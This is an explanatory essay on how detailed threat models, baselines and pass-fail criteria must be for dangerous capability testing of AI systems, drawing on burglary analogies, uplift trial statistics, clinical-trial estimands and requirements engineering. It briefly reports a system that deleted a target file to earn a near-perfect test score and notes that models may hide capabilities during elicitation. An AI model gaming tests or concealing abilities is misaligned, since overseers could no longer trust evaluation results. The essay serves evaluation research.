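# How specific a threat model must be before an AI system can be tested against it

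## What threat models and capability tests are

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm. Most of this testing concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI systems that could carry out AI research by themselves. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. Each is based on a threat model, which is a statement of who could cause harm with an AI system, by what route, and with what result. The evaluator uses the threat model to choose the task and interpret the outcome. A threat model can be one vague line or many pages long, and it is still an open question how much of it an evaluator must write down before reaching a verdict from a test.

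### The terms, with a burglar

Suppose the owner of a hardware shop wants to know whether selling a new lock-opening tool would lead to more burglaries. She might begin with the threat model that people without training could use the tool to get into houses and steal from them. This specifies a type of person, a route and a result, and leaves almost everything else open. A risk scenario is one concrete instance of a threat model, with a named type of actor, target, resources and time frame. For example, a nineteen-year-old with no experience and fifty dollars to spend tries the back door of a row house while the family is away for the weekend. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a practitioners' guide from the security company Pattern Labs, makes the same distinction. One of its threat models is AI help that lets cybersecurity experts build attack tools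 that previously only states could build. A scenario adds a class of targets, a time frame and other details, so one threat model can cover many scenarios.

The nineteen-year-old is the threat actor, and the shop owner describes him by his skill, money, time and equipment. His pathway is the sequence of stages he has to get through: choose a house, reach the back door unseen, open the lock, find something worth taking, carry it off, sell it. He can already manage most of these, but he can't open the lock. That makes the lock the bottleneck, the stage at which an actor like him would usually fail without help. A different actor can have a different bottleneck. A cleaner who has a key can get in easily but has trouble selling the jewelry, so a better lock-opening tool wouldn't help her. Gekker and colleagues reach the same result in a worked cyber example, where skill at scouting the organization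 from outside is no longer worth testing once they assume that the attacker is an employee of the target.

To find out what the tool adds, the owner needs to know what the burglar could do without it. His baseline is a screwdriver and online videos. Uplift is how much more he can achieve with the tool than with the baseline. Suppose she recruits forty untrained volunteers and gives the tool to half of them. Without it, 4 out of 20 open the lock within ten minutes; with it, 12 out of 20 do. The success rate rises from 20 to 60 percent, an uplift of 40 percentage points. Some studies instead report odds, which are successes divided by failures. Here the odds rise from 4/16, or 0.25, to 12/8, or 1.5. The same result can therefore be correctly reported as a tripling of the success rate or a sixfold increase in the odds.

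CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, compares an actor's ability to cause harm to a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs, such as expertise, money, premises or contacts. An AI system adds a few more, and the evaluator tests whether the ladder now reaches the gate beyond which the harm becomes feasible. The height of the gate represents how hard the harm is to bring about. The evaluator must also decide the harm level, or how bad the harm would be, since a shop might tolerate a tool that leads to stolen bicycles but refuse one that leads to burgled houses.

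The owner still has to decide how much help is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as abilities, fixed in advance, at which extra safety measures become necessary. "The tool lets an untrained person open an ordinary door" could be one. But two honest people can look at 12 out of 20 and disagree about whether the tool "lets" an untrained person in, so she also needs a pass-fail criterion, a rule fixed before the test that turns results into a verdict. For example, the tool stays behind the counter if at least half the volunteers with it open this make of lock within ten minutes and no more than a quarter of those without it do. Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to argue about this at the design stage, because a disagreement then does far less damage than one over the results.

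### Three forms of test

An AI system is harder to assess than a lock-opening tool because it can do part of the work itself as well as give advice, and because nobody can tell from its design what it can do. Evaluators have to infer its abilities from its behavior, mostly in three ways.

The kind of capability test that takes the least effort to run is a set of questions or automated tasks that the system completes alone and a computer marks. In computer security the usual task is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the system has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Such tests are quick and easy to repeat on the next model, but it can be hard to tell what they measure. Gekker and colleagues illustrate this with a task that involves finding a flaw in some code. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may remember the solution. If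 it did not, but the model can search the internet, it may look the answer up. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online.

Trials with people measure uplift directly. The organizers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give one the AI system and the other only the baseline tools, set both the same task and compare success rates, as the shop owner did with her forty volunteers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the drawbacks. The trials take a lot of time and money, and a small one can miss a real effect in the statistical noise. They are also biased toward overstating the effect, because the organizers give participants a clear goal, a workplace and materials, which a real attacker would have to find for himself.

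In expert probing, also called red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from an AI system and then judge how good that help was. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes one such exercise. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the sort a world-leading specialist could give). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it 0. All the experts used the same model and scale, so their ratings presumably differed because of what they asked and what they already knew.

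Developers combine these forms. For known biological weapons, Anthropic used automated tasks and red teaming, and for novel ones it added design problems on which it compared the model with skilled people. Several of its scores came from an earlier version of the model without refusal training, because a refusal gets the same score as a lack of knowledge. Trying to draw out a system's best performance in this way is called elicitation. Without it, a low score is little evidence that the system lacks the capability.

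### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling out a capability means showing that the system lacks it, and ruling one in means showing that the system has it. Evidence that is enough to do one is rarely enough to do the other.

Ruling out a pathway can take little testing, because the pathway fails if any necessary stage fails. If untrained volunteers cannot open the lock even with the tool, the shop owner has no need to study how they would sell the jewelry. This inference assumes that the volunteers tried as hard as a burglar would and that there is no other way in, such as an open window. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that an AI model that fails on one supposed bottleneck may still help in ways that nobody tested. It also describes a sequence of assessments that take increasing effort. A developer first asks whether the new model is weaker than an older one that it has already found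 safe. If it isn't, the developer tests particular bottlenecks. If the model succeeds at all of those, the developer simulates long stretches of the pathway, often with human participants.

Google DeepMind normally uses these tests to rule out danger. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how the company sets a threshold at which misuse could occur, maps it to a score on a suite of tasks, and takes any lower score as grounds for saying that the model needs no safeguards against that misuse. They call this argument an "inability" case. Its weak point is the mapping, because somebody has to justify the claim that real-world danger begins at this score and not at a lower one.

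A high score does not by itself rule a danger in. A volunteer who can open a lock on a shop counter may still be unable to burgle a house. To rule a danger in, the evaluator needs evidence about the rest of the pathway, or a test realistic enough to include most of it. Sometimes the results are not enough to rule a danger either in or out. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that, after tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "high" in its own framework. It made a stronger claim the next month, when it released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level.

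A developer cannot leave the question in that middle region for long, because it must decide what to do with its model. It can release the model as it is, release it with stronger safeguards (refusal training, filters, account checks, monitoring), or hold it back. Gekker and colleagues point out that test errors in either direction do harm. If a test misses a dangerous ability, people make high-stakes decisions based on a false belief. If it is too strict, it delays useful products with no gain in safety, and people may stop trusting it before it correctly identifies a danger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the consequences of crossing a threshold also vary by company. Some have fixed in advance which safeguards follow, and others carry out another risk assessment once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one possible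 outcome, in which the same model is offered in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations with a legitimate use in those fields can apply for Mythos.

### One instruction, two tests

Now give two teams the same instruction: test this model for CBRN uplift.

The first team recruits people without biology training, lets half of them use the model and the other half only the internet, and asks everyone to write a laboratory plan for one stage of a pathway. Specialists judge which plans would work. The second team recruits similar people and splits them the same way, but has them carry out several stages by hand in a laboratory. If the model writes good plans but its users are clumsy with equipment, the first team will report large uplift and the second will report none, even though both followed the instruction.

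In one study that CSIS describes, nonexperts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet. In another, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI access had no significant effect on how many people completed a multistage task. The results are hard to compare directly because the two studies may have used different models, and a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect. Still, a developer who had seen only one of the studies would have come away with a very different view from a developer who had seen only the other. The 4.7 figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people succeeded with the internet alone. If one in ten did, about one in three succeeded with the model, but if half did, more than four in five succeeded with it.

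The instruction also leaves open whether the actor is a novice or a funded team of chemists, and whether the actor means to build a weapon or steal one. The Frontier Model Forum observes that building and stealing need different tests. "CBRN uplift" falls far short of the standard in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same determination about the same model.

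Describing a scenario in more detail helps up to a point. But a shop owner who bases her whole criterion on one make of back-door lock will learn nothing about windows, and she may declare the tool harmless on that basis. Her scenario is over-specified, meaning it is so narrow that a test built on it misses other likely routes to the same harm. The open questions are how much detail two teams need in order to agree, and how much more they can add before the test they agree on becomes too narrow.

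### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

For known weapons, the leading developers now mostly treat their models as dangerous without waiting for proof. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, though it concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model passes that threshold. OpenAI did something similar in July 2025, when it applied its High level for biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence. Its GPT-6.2 models have the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Once safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has passed the threshold, and Anthropic says it may then devote less time to that question.

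The difficult arguments are now about the next threshold up. For Anthropic, this is whether a model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of tests for Critical biological capability. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its upper threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It has since changed the threshold, according to the list of revisions in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The wording matters a lot in cyber too, where OpenAI's Critical level depends partly on whether a model can break into "many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

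Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 was below the upper biology threshold as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of his many system card reviews, agreed with the decision and quoted the figures. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, and no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He could not find any indication of "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

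## Conceptual analysis: the details a pass-fail criterion needs

Mowshowitz looked for the feasibility score that would have changed Anthropic's verdict and did not find one. An evaluator writes down such a score last, and it means little unless several earlier choices have already been written down. Gekker and colleagues arrange those choices as a chain that runs from a decision somebody has to make, through a threat model, a risk scenario and a critical capability, to a threshold.

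### From a decision to a number

In Gekker and colleagues' worked example, a decision maker has to say whether an AI system may go into use. The worry is that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. Before anyone designs a task, the decision maker settles who will read the results and what they will do with them. Gekker and colleagues assume that experts will weigh the results instead of relying on an automatic verdict, and that the decision covers one jurisdiction for the coming year. Settling these details first removes a lot of work later. For example, if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody has to write a nuclear scenario.

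The evaluators next define the threat model and the scenarios, which cover any kind of infrastructure but only attacks by insiders, meaning developers the plant employs. They then look for the critical capability, which can be a bottleneck, the hardest part of the job, or something that lets an attacker work at a much larger scale. They rule out general programming skill and knowledge of the plant because the insider already has both. They choose the ability to spread from one machine to others inside the network while still running malicious code.

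The test also has to include the security products that the state's infrastructure uses now or will use next year, because code that an ordinary product would catch will do little damage in a monitored network. Under the final criterion, the system crosses the line if, 10 percent of the time, it can write code that spreads through such a network and causes damage, for instance by wiping a server.

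Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to have three properties. It must be measurable without great difficulty. There must be good reason to think that crossing it makes the threat more likely. It must also be easy to resolve, so that experts who look at the same results agree on whether the system has crossed it.

Their own criterion does well on the first two and less well on the third, because "10 percent of the time" has more than one reading. A system scores 10 percent if it beats one kind of network on every attempt and fails against nine others, or if it succeeds once in ten attempts against each of them. If the utility runs the one kind of network that the first system beats, that system is much more dangerous. The criterion also leaves open how many attempts the evaluators must make. A system with a true success rate of 10 percent has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in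 a row, so ten failures are weak evidence that a system falls short of the criterion. The chance of failing every time drops below 5 percent only at 29 attempts.

A threshold can have all three properties and still not justify the safeguards it triggers. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) gives criteria for choosing which capabilities should trigger costly safeguards. The capability must connect to a plausible threat model. It must be hard to protect against, because if a cheap safeguard exists, people can adopt it at once. The potential damage must be very high, which he puts at a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The capability should be one that AI systems might have fairly soon. And its description must be good enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", his name for the hardest relevant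 test that anyone could run in practice.

The need for detail comes from that last criterion. Karnofsky points out that company policies of the time used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which could be tested in many ways. His own version for basic chemical and biological weapons describes an actor with a college education, moderate time and money, and no deep expertise. The AI system must advise this person as well as a human expert could, so that an attempt would have a substantial chance of success. "Substantial" still needs a number, but a team could use that description to start recruiting participants, which it could not do with "meaningfully improved assistance".

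### Six things to write down

A criterion is specific enough if two competent teams could not build reasonable tests from it and get opposite verdicts on the same system. Engineers who write requirements use much the same standard. One way to find out which details matter is to delete one from a complete criterion and see whether the teams could then get opposite verdicts.

This example fills the gaps in the Pattern Labs criterion with invented values. Developers at a water utility, each with no security training and one month to spend, have a version of the AI system that does not refuse requests. A comparison group of similar developers has the internet and public tools. Everyone tries to extend their access from an office machine to the servers that control the pumps. Losing those servers would cut off a city's water for a day. The system crosses the threshold if at least 30 percent of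 the people with it succeed and their success rate is at least 20 percentage points above the comparison group's.

Suppose the threat model no longer describes the actor. One team recruits lone developers and gives them an afternoon, while another recruits groups of five and gives them three months. If the AI system mostly saves people the time it takes to learn a new field, the first team will find a large uplift. The second may find none, because after three months the comparison groups have learned the field on their own. Calling the actor a "novice" does not prevent this. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a capstone project at Tsinghua University, describes an actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. The word "novice"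 describes the first two at most. Zhang wants evaluators to fix all six before the test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial.

If the criterion doesn't specify a baseline, one team can give its comparison group a search engine and another can give it last year's AI model. If last year's model was good, the first team will report a big effect and the second a small one. Comparing each model with the previous one also lets small gains add up. Under a rule of "no more than 10 points better than the previous model", five releases that each add 6 points would raise the success rate by 30 points without breaking the rule. Tying the baseline to a date would prevent this. Karnofsky does something like this in his tripwire for state weapons programs, where the standard is what a well-resourced team of top experts could do as of 2023.

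The pathway stage matters because an AI system can be excellent at one stage of an attack and poor at another. If the criterion only mentions attacks on a utility, one team may test whether the system can find a flaw in the utility's software, while another tests whether it can help an intruder move through the network unnoticed. Somebody also has to show that the named stage really is the bottleneck. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a developer that promised to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely actors, attack pathways, bottlenecks and harms. The reviewers gave the developer 25 percent for how precisely it had defined its method, partly because it had not explained how it would identify the bottlenecks.

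If a threat model doesn't specify a level of harm, two teams can use it to test very different tasks. One might count a single wiped server as success, while the other requires a whole city to lose water for a day. The second outcome takes many more steps, including getting past operators who can run the pumps by hand, so a system could reach the 30 percent line in the first test and make no progress in the second. The Pattern Labs criterion also leaves the level of harm unclear, since it counts one wiped server as damage but doesn't connect that damage to the infrastructure failing.

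Two teams can get different results if their access conditions differ. One team can test the public service, with its refusals and monitoring, and report that nobody got any help. The other can test a copy with the refusal training removed and report that a third of the participants succeeded. Gekker and colleagues call the first quantity residual risk, which assumes that nobody gets around the safeguards, and the second absolute risk, which is the risk from the system itself. Which one to measure depends on how the developer plans to release the model. Zhang is concerned with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can never recall the model, so a test of the public service doesn't measure the relevant risk.

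Without a decision rule, two teams can run the same trial, get the same data and still disagree about the result. Suppose 35 percent of participants succeed with the system and 20 percent succeed without it. A team that cares about the absolute rate could conclude that the system has exceeded the threshold, while a team that requires a 20-point increase will conclude that it has not, because the increase is only 15 points. Teams can also disagree about scoring. Gekker and colleagues mention systems that get most of a long task right and fail at the last step. All-or-nothing scoring gives these systems zero, which may be correct if the worry is an AI system acting alone. But if the worry is a human attacker who could do the last step himself, partial credit is the better measure.

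The list leaves out two possible items, the target and elicitation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) treats the target as a separate item alongside the actor and the type of attack. Whether to list it separately or include it in the pathway and the harm level is probably a matter of taste. Two teams that put different amounts of effort into elicitation will get different results, but the right amount follows from items already on the list. The evaluators should get at least as much out of the system as the assumed actor could, under the assumed access conditions and in the assumed time.

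### What drug trials and political science already worked out

Clinical trials had a version of this problem. Two trials of the same drug could answer different questions without anybody noticing, for example because one counted patients who stopped taking the drug and the other left them out. The remedy was the estimand, which FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American edition of an international guideline, defines as a precise description of the treatment effect a trial is meant to estimate. Before the trial, researchers must specify the treatments they are comparing, the population, the variable they will measure for each patient, and a summary for the whole group, such as a difference in success rates. They must also address "intercurrent events", which occur after treatment begins and change what the measurements mean. *The Estimands Framework and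 Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) counts these events as a fifth component and reports that the pharmaceutical industry has adopted the framework widely.

Most of this carries over directly. The population corresponds to the actor, the treatments to the baseline and the AI system under its access conditions, the variable to success at the pathway stage, and the summary to half of the decision rule. The list of six lacks intercurrent events, which can decide the result. Suppose 40 volunteers have the AI system and 40 do not. In the group without it, 4 people succeed, or 10 percent. In the group with it, 10 people get annoyed by refusals and stop using the system, and one of them succeeds. Of the 30 who keep using it, 12 succeed.

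The guideline's treatment policy strategy counts everybody, whether or not they gave up on the system. This gives 13 successes out of 40, an uplift of 22.5 points. A composite strategy treats giving up as a failure, which gives 12 out of 40 and an uplift of 20 points. A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened without the refusals. If the 10 who gave up would have done as well as the other 30, then 16 out of 40 would have succeeded, an uplift of 30 points. With a threshold of 25 points, whether the system passes depends on the strategy.

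Which number is right depends on the threat model. An attacker who relies on the public service will meet the same refusals, and some attackers will give up, so it is fair to count everybody. An attacker with a downloaded copy can remove the refusals, so the hypothetical number applies. It is better to measure that number with a version that doesn't refuse than to guess it, because the people who gave up may have been the least determined.

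The guideline also sensibly limits how much detail a description needs. The FDA notes that a description could in theory cover a single missed dose or a dose taken at the wrong hour, but researchers need not mention such things if they do not expect them to affect how anyone interprets the variable. This rule is close to the deletion test, but the judgment is still not easy. In EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), written six years after the international text was final, specialists were still asking for more guidance on how to choose which events to name.

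An estimand defines a quantity but does not connect it to what people are worried about. A trial of a cancer drug can measure survival, which is what patients care about. Nobody can ethically measure completed attacks, so an AI evaluator measures something else and must argue that it stands in for them. Social scientists have more experience with this step because they often measure things that nobody can observe directly. Adcock and Collier (2001) describe four levels in *Measurement Validity*. The first is a background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word like "democracy". A researcher narrows it to a systematized concept with an explicit definition, then builds indicators, then produces scores. Someone who objects that a country's democracy score is too high may mean that the indicator captures the definition poorly or that the definition leaves out something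 important, and the two complaints need different answers.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. For instance, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping offer only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding, such as whether a true generalization counts. "CBRN uplift" is also a background concept. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) narrows it from the general worry that AI may contribute to chemical and biological weapons to the specific hypothesis that an AI model could replace an expert adviser and so greatly expand the number of people able to produce them. That hypothesis could be tested by having novices with the model compete against novices with a human adviser. A worry about new types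 of weapon would need a quite different test.

Wallach and colleagues stress that the separate second level also lets people who are not AI specialists take part. A plant engineer may be unable to comment usefully on the code of an automated test, but she can read "an insider with a month to spend who spreads from an office machine to the pump servers" and point out that the office machines and the pump servers are on separate networks.

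Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, add that evaluators need to define more than a precise concept. They also have to define the amount they are measuring (an average, a maximum, a rate), the instances they score, and the population those instances come from. Their example is a search assistant that sometimes produces stereotypes. Evaluators who want to know how often this happens in ordinary use will badly overestimate the rate if they collect data from people trying to provoke it. Testing for misuse with a sample of ordinary conversations would produce the opposite error. Nearly any system would look harmless, because ordinary users almost never try to attack a water utility.

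### How large is "material"?

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards if its model gives "material uplift" to novices, and asks a team to run a trial. The team cannot work out from the promise how many people to recruit.

The usual approach fixes two error rates. A 5 percent significance level means that if the system has no effect, the trial will wrongly report one 5 percent of the time. Power of 80 percent means that if the effect is as large as the team assumed, the trial will detect it 80 percent of the time. With those choices, the number of people in each group is roughly

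n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without the system and p₂ the rate with it. The constant comes from the two error rates. If 10 percent succeed without the system and the team wants to detect a rise to 20 percent, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the denominator is 0.01, so n is about 196. To detect a rise to 50 percent, the bracket is 0.34 and the denominator 0.16, and about 17 people will do.

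| Success rate without the system | Rate the trial must be able to detect | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 196 | 325 |
| 10% | 30% | 59 | 97 |
| 10% | 50% | 17 | 28 |

A team that takes "material" to mean a doubling needs more than eleven times as many people as a team that takes it to mean a fivefold increase. If the true effect is a doubling, the second team's smaller trial will find a significant effect only about one time in eight. The rest of the time it will report no significant uplift, and a reader who thinks a doubling is alarming will be falsely reassured. Because the promise doesn't specify the size of a "material uplift", a team can't use it to choose between these trials or to design one.

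Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that teams plan for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They express it as the success rate with the AI system divided by the rate without it, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. They also want 95 percent power, because missing a dangerous effect costs more than a false alarm. With a baseline of 10 percent, this means the 28 people per group in the last row. Their review of past trials includes some with 8, 10 and 25 people per condition. If success is a yes-or-no matter and the baseline is 10 percent, 25 people per group at 80 percent power can reliably detect nothing smaller than a rise to about 42 percent. (Several of those trials scored plans or answers on a scale, which can get by with fewer people.)

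A criterion based on the ratio of success rates with and without the system can mislead when the baseline is high or low. If 30 percent of people succeed without the system, a ratio of 5 is impossible because it would require a 150 percent success rate. The system could raise the success rate to 100 percent and still not meet the criterion. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. But with a true baseline of 10 percent and 8 people in the comparison group, there is a 43 percent chance that none of them succeeds, so this result would often occur by chance. A criterion that sets both a minimum success rate and a minimum gap in percentage points avoids both problems.

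Showing that there is no uplift also requires specifying an effect size. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which the team fixes a margin beforehand and then tests whether the effect lies inside it. If the system has no effect and the baseline is 10 percent, showing that the uplift is below 10 percentage points takes about 111 people per group, at the same 5 percent level and 80 percent power. A trial with 17 people per group is too small to show this. If 2 people succeed without the system and 4 with it, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 14 points to a rise of about 37.

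### Ruling out with less detail

An evaluator can avoid much of this work by finding a stage that all the pathways share and showing that the actor fails there even with the AI system. Because a pathway fails if any one of its stages does, this result rules out every pathway.

Goemans and colleagues make an argument of this kind for cyberattacks in the form of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Testing every scenario is infeasible, so they start with the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities. In one, the AI system raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They reason that a system that can't do this is unlikely to be a serious concern in other scenarios. Karnofsky similarly argued that vague threat models and easy tests were good enough for the models of 2024,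 because a model that failed the easy tests was far from the threshold under almost any interpretation of it.

So the claim that ruling out needs less detail than ruling in is correct about the scenario. The harm level can stay vague, since the actor never gets as far as the harm. The baseline is unnecessary too, because if nobody succeeds with the system, it has not raised anybody's success rate. The other four items are still needed. The actor is the easiest to overlook, but a failure counts only at a stage where the assumed actor depends on the system. If a tool is useless for choosing which house to burgle, that failure rules out nothing, because the nineteen-year-old can choose one himself.

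The shortcut also fails if there is a way around the stage. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that success at the proxy task, the safe stand-in that evaluators use, must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. Evaluators can argue for this when the attacker is a person, provided that they understand the routes as well as the attacker does. It is much harder when an AI system acts alone, since it may take a route that no human would. Gekker and colleagues describe a system that had to fix a program so that its output matched a certain file. The system deleted the file, produced no output, and got a nearly perfect score. Since evaluators missed that way through a test they had written, they should not be confident of foreseeing every way around a stage in the real world.

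One response is to define the stage so broadly that there is no way around it, such as "get into the house" instead of "open the back door". But a broad stage is harder to turn into a task, because the evaluators must give the system a fair chance at doors, windows, borrowed keys and talking its way in. Goemans and colleagues instead limit their claim. Their tests cover conventional attacks, which people understand from experience. For new kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety case if a problem turns up, so the tests alone do not rule out cyber risk.

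Weak elicitation is the other way the argument can fail. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), developers can easily show that a system has a dangerous capability by having it complete the proxy tasks, but they have more trouble showing that it lacks one, because the system might not reveal what it can do. The suggested check is to train the system further on the proxy tasks and see whether it then succeeds. Ruling out is still the easier job in one respect, because it takes less description of the scenario, but it takes more work on the system. The 29 failures in a row are part of that work, and they count only if each attempt was a good one.

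When an evaluator tries to rule a danger in, by contrast, one success removes any doubt about hidden ability, but the evaluator then needs the rest of the pathway, and with it all six items. The closest practical approach is Karnofsky's limit evals, such as one in which a beginner, guided by the AI model at every step, must complete a harmless task that is as hard as making a weapon. He concedes that a model could pass and still lack the dangerous capability, since a controlled test differs from real conditions. But he thinks that, with no practical way left to find out, people should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. In effect, he stops requiring proof of danger and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the model is safe.

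The shortcut stops working as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, but that such arguments would not remain the main ones as capabilities grew. By February 2026, Zhang notes, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that a clear rule-out of its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Once a system gets past the shared stage, evaluators have to assess each pathway separately, with its own actor, baseline and harm level. They then have to write the missing detail when the stakes are higher and they have less time.

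### Stating the assumptions

Every pass-fail verdict rests on claims that the test itself cannot check, and Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify them. For an existing model, the claims are that the evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm, that the proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Forecasts about future models need further claims. Developers often rely on warning signs, abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones do. This works only if the dangerous ability cannot appear without the warning sign and the gap between the two is long enough to run the test. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting how long that gap will be, or even whether there will be a gap.

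Barnett and Thiergart propose publishing the assumptions and letting regulators stop development when those assumptions are not well justified. The second proposal demands much more than the first. Wallach and colleagues answer people who say they already think about their assumptions by arguing that writing them down should then take little effort, and may turn up some they had missed. But Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, above all for AI systems that act on their own. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore have to stop a great deal of work at once, while one who applied it loosely would end up accepting boilerplate. Someone who thinks the danger is near may accept the first outcome, and Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, seem willing to. The case for publishing the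 assumptions does not depend on giving regulators this power.

They acknowledge that publishing a detailed list could point attackers to new routes. Publishing also does not make the assumptions true, and a developer could fill in all six items and still get the actor wrong. But it does let outsiders make more specific objections. A security engineer who reads only "no material uplift" can only say that she is not convinced. If the developer has written that an insider cannot reach the pump servers without first defeating a particular kind of security product, she can look for a utility where an insider could reach them without doing so.

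## Practice in engineering and nuclear security: testable requirements and defined adversaries

Someone can object as precisely as that engineer did only if the developer has written a statement that an outsider can check. Systems engineers, who divide the design of spacecraft and other large products among many teams, routinely write such statements and call them requirements. Nuclear regulators have a problem closer to the AI evaluator's. They have to describe an attacker who may never come, in enough detail that a power plant can prepare for him and an inspector can tell whether it has.

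### What makes a requirement verifiable

A requirement is verifiable if someone can check whether the product meets it and a second person who repeats the check will get the same answer. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), deals separately with the qualities of a single requirement, the qualities of a whole set, and wording. Modern Requirements, a software vendor, says a single requirement should be necessary, complete, singular, unambiguous, correct and verifiable. Its example of a bad requirement is "Increase website speed", which it corrects by asking for an increase of one second. The number helps, but a tester still doesn't know how fast the site was before or under what conditions to measure it, such as on an office computer or on a phone with a weak signal.

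NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist in the agency's Systems Engineering Handbook, has stricter rules. A requirement contains the word "shall", since "will" marks a fact or a purpose and "should" marks a goal. Each statement has one subject, one predicate and one thought. Performance values come with tolerances. Writers also have to avoid words that can't be verified, such as "safe", "adequate", "sufficient", "robust" and most words that end in "ly". "Meaningfully improved assistance", the phrase Karnofsky complained about, would break this rule because of "meaningfully". The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), adds a rule about form. According to INCOSE's summary of the guide, every requirement should follow one sentence pattern with slots to fill. This makes an empty slot easy to see.

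NASA recognizes four ways to check a requirement. For a drawbridge, engineers can load a beam and measure how far it bends (test), raise the bridge and watch it go up (demonstration), look at the welds (inspection), or calculate how the bridge would behave in a storm they can't arrange (analysis). NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix* describes a table in which engineers list each "shall" statement with an identifier, its source document and the method for checking it. If a row has no method, they can see the gap before they build anything.

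All of this concerns verification, which checks the product against the requirement. Validation of a requirement checks the requirement itself against what people need. LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2022), a university course module on space systems, includes the difference among its learning goals. An AI developer could require that its model get fewer than 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, and anyone with the answer key could verify the result. Marking the answers would not show whether a model that gets 59 is safe to release, which is a question of validation. Google DeepMind's "inability" argument has the same kind of problem at its weak point, the mapping from real-world danger to a score on a suite of tasks.

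### Rewriting a vague threshold

Here is an invented threshold: "We will apply appropriate safeguards if a model could significantly help low-skilled actors carry out damaging cyberattacks." It sounds like many real ones, but that doesn't make it a good one. In *Writing Good Requirements* (1993), Ivy Hooks warned engineers that if they used existing specifications as a guide, they might be copying poor examples. A company that borrows its threshold from a rival's framework runs the same risk.

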